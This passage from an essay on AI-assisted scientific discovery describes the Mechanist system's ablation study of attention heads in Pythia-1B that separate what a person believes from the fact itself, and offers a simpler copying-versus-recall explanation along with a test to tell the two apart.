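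This is closer to Darden's picture of discovery than a search over edges is. The system can borrow an outline from another field and revise it when a test fails. Its designers report that it ran experiments more reliably than two competing systems when reproducing 16 published papers. They also report that its hypotheses got higher ratings for novelty, impact and testability, though these ratings don't measure whether a hypothesis is true.

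One of Mechanist's own findings is about how language models sometimes confuse what is true with what somebody believes. If a prompt mentions that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or give the true location when asked what James believes. Mechanist hypothesised that two computations interfere with each other, and it looked for attention heads responsible for each.

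| Heads set to zero in Pythia-1B | Accuracy on what the person believes | Accuracy on the fact itself |
|---|---|---|
| Head 4.1 | Falls from 0.86 to 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Heads 9.1, 7.5 and 12.1 | Rises to 1.00 | Falls from 0.78 to 0.21 |

Neither change harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text much. The two sets of heads clearly do different things, and the rise to 1.00 fits the idea that they compete. Wang, Fang and colleagues call the result a mechanism theory of belief and describe the heads as belief heads.

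The numbers in the table can also be explained without giving belief a special role. A model that simply repeated whichever place the prompt mentioned would score 1.00 on what James believes and close to zero on the fact. Head 4.1 may therefore help to copy a place from the prompt, while the other three help to recall one from training. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone, perhaps by saying that James once lived there, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If removing the three heads still made the model answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, "belief" would be the wrong word for that placeholder.
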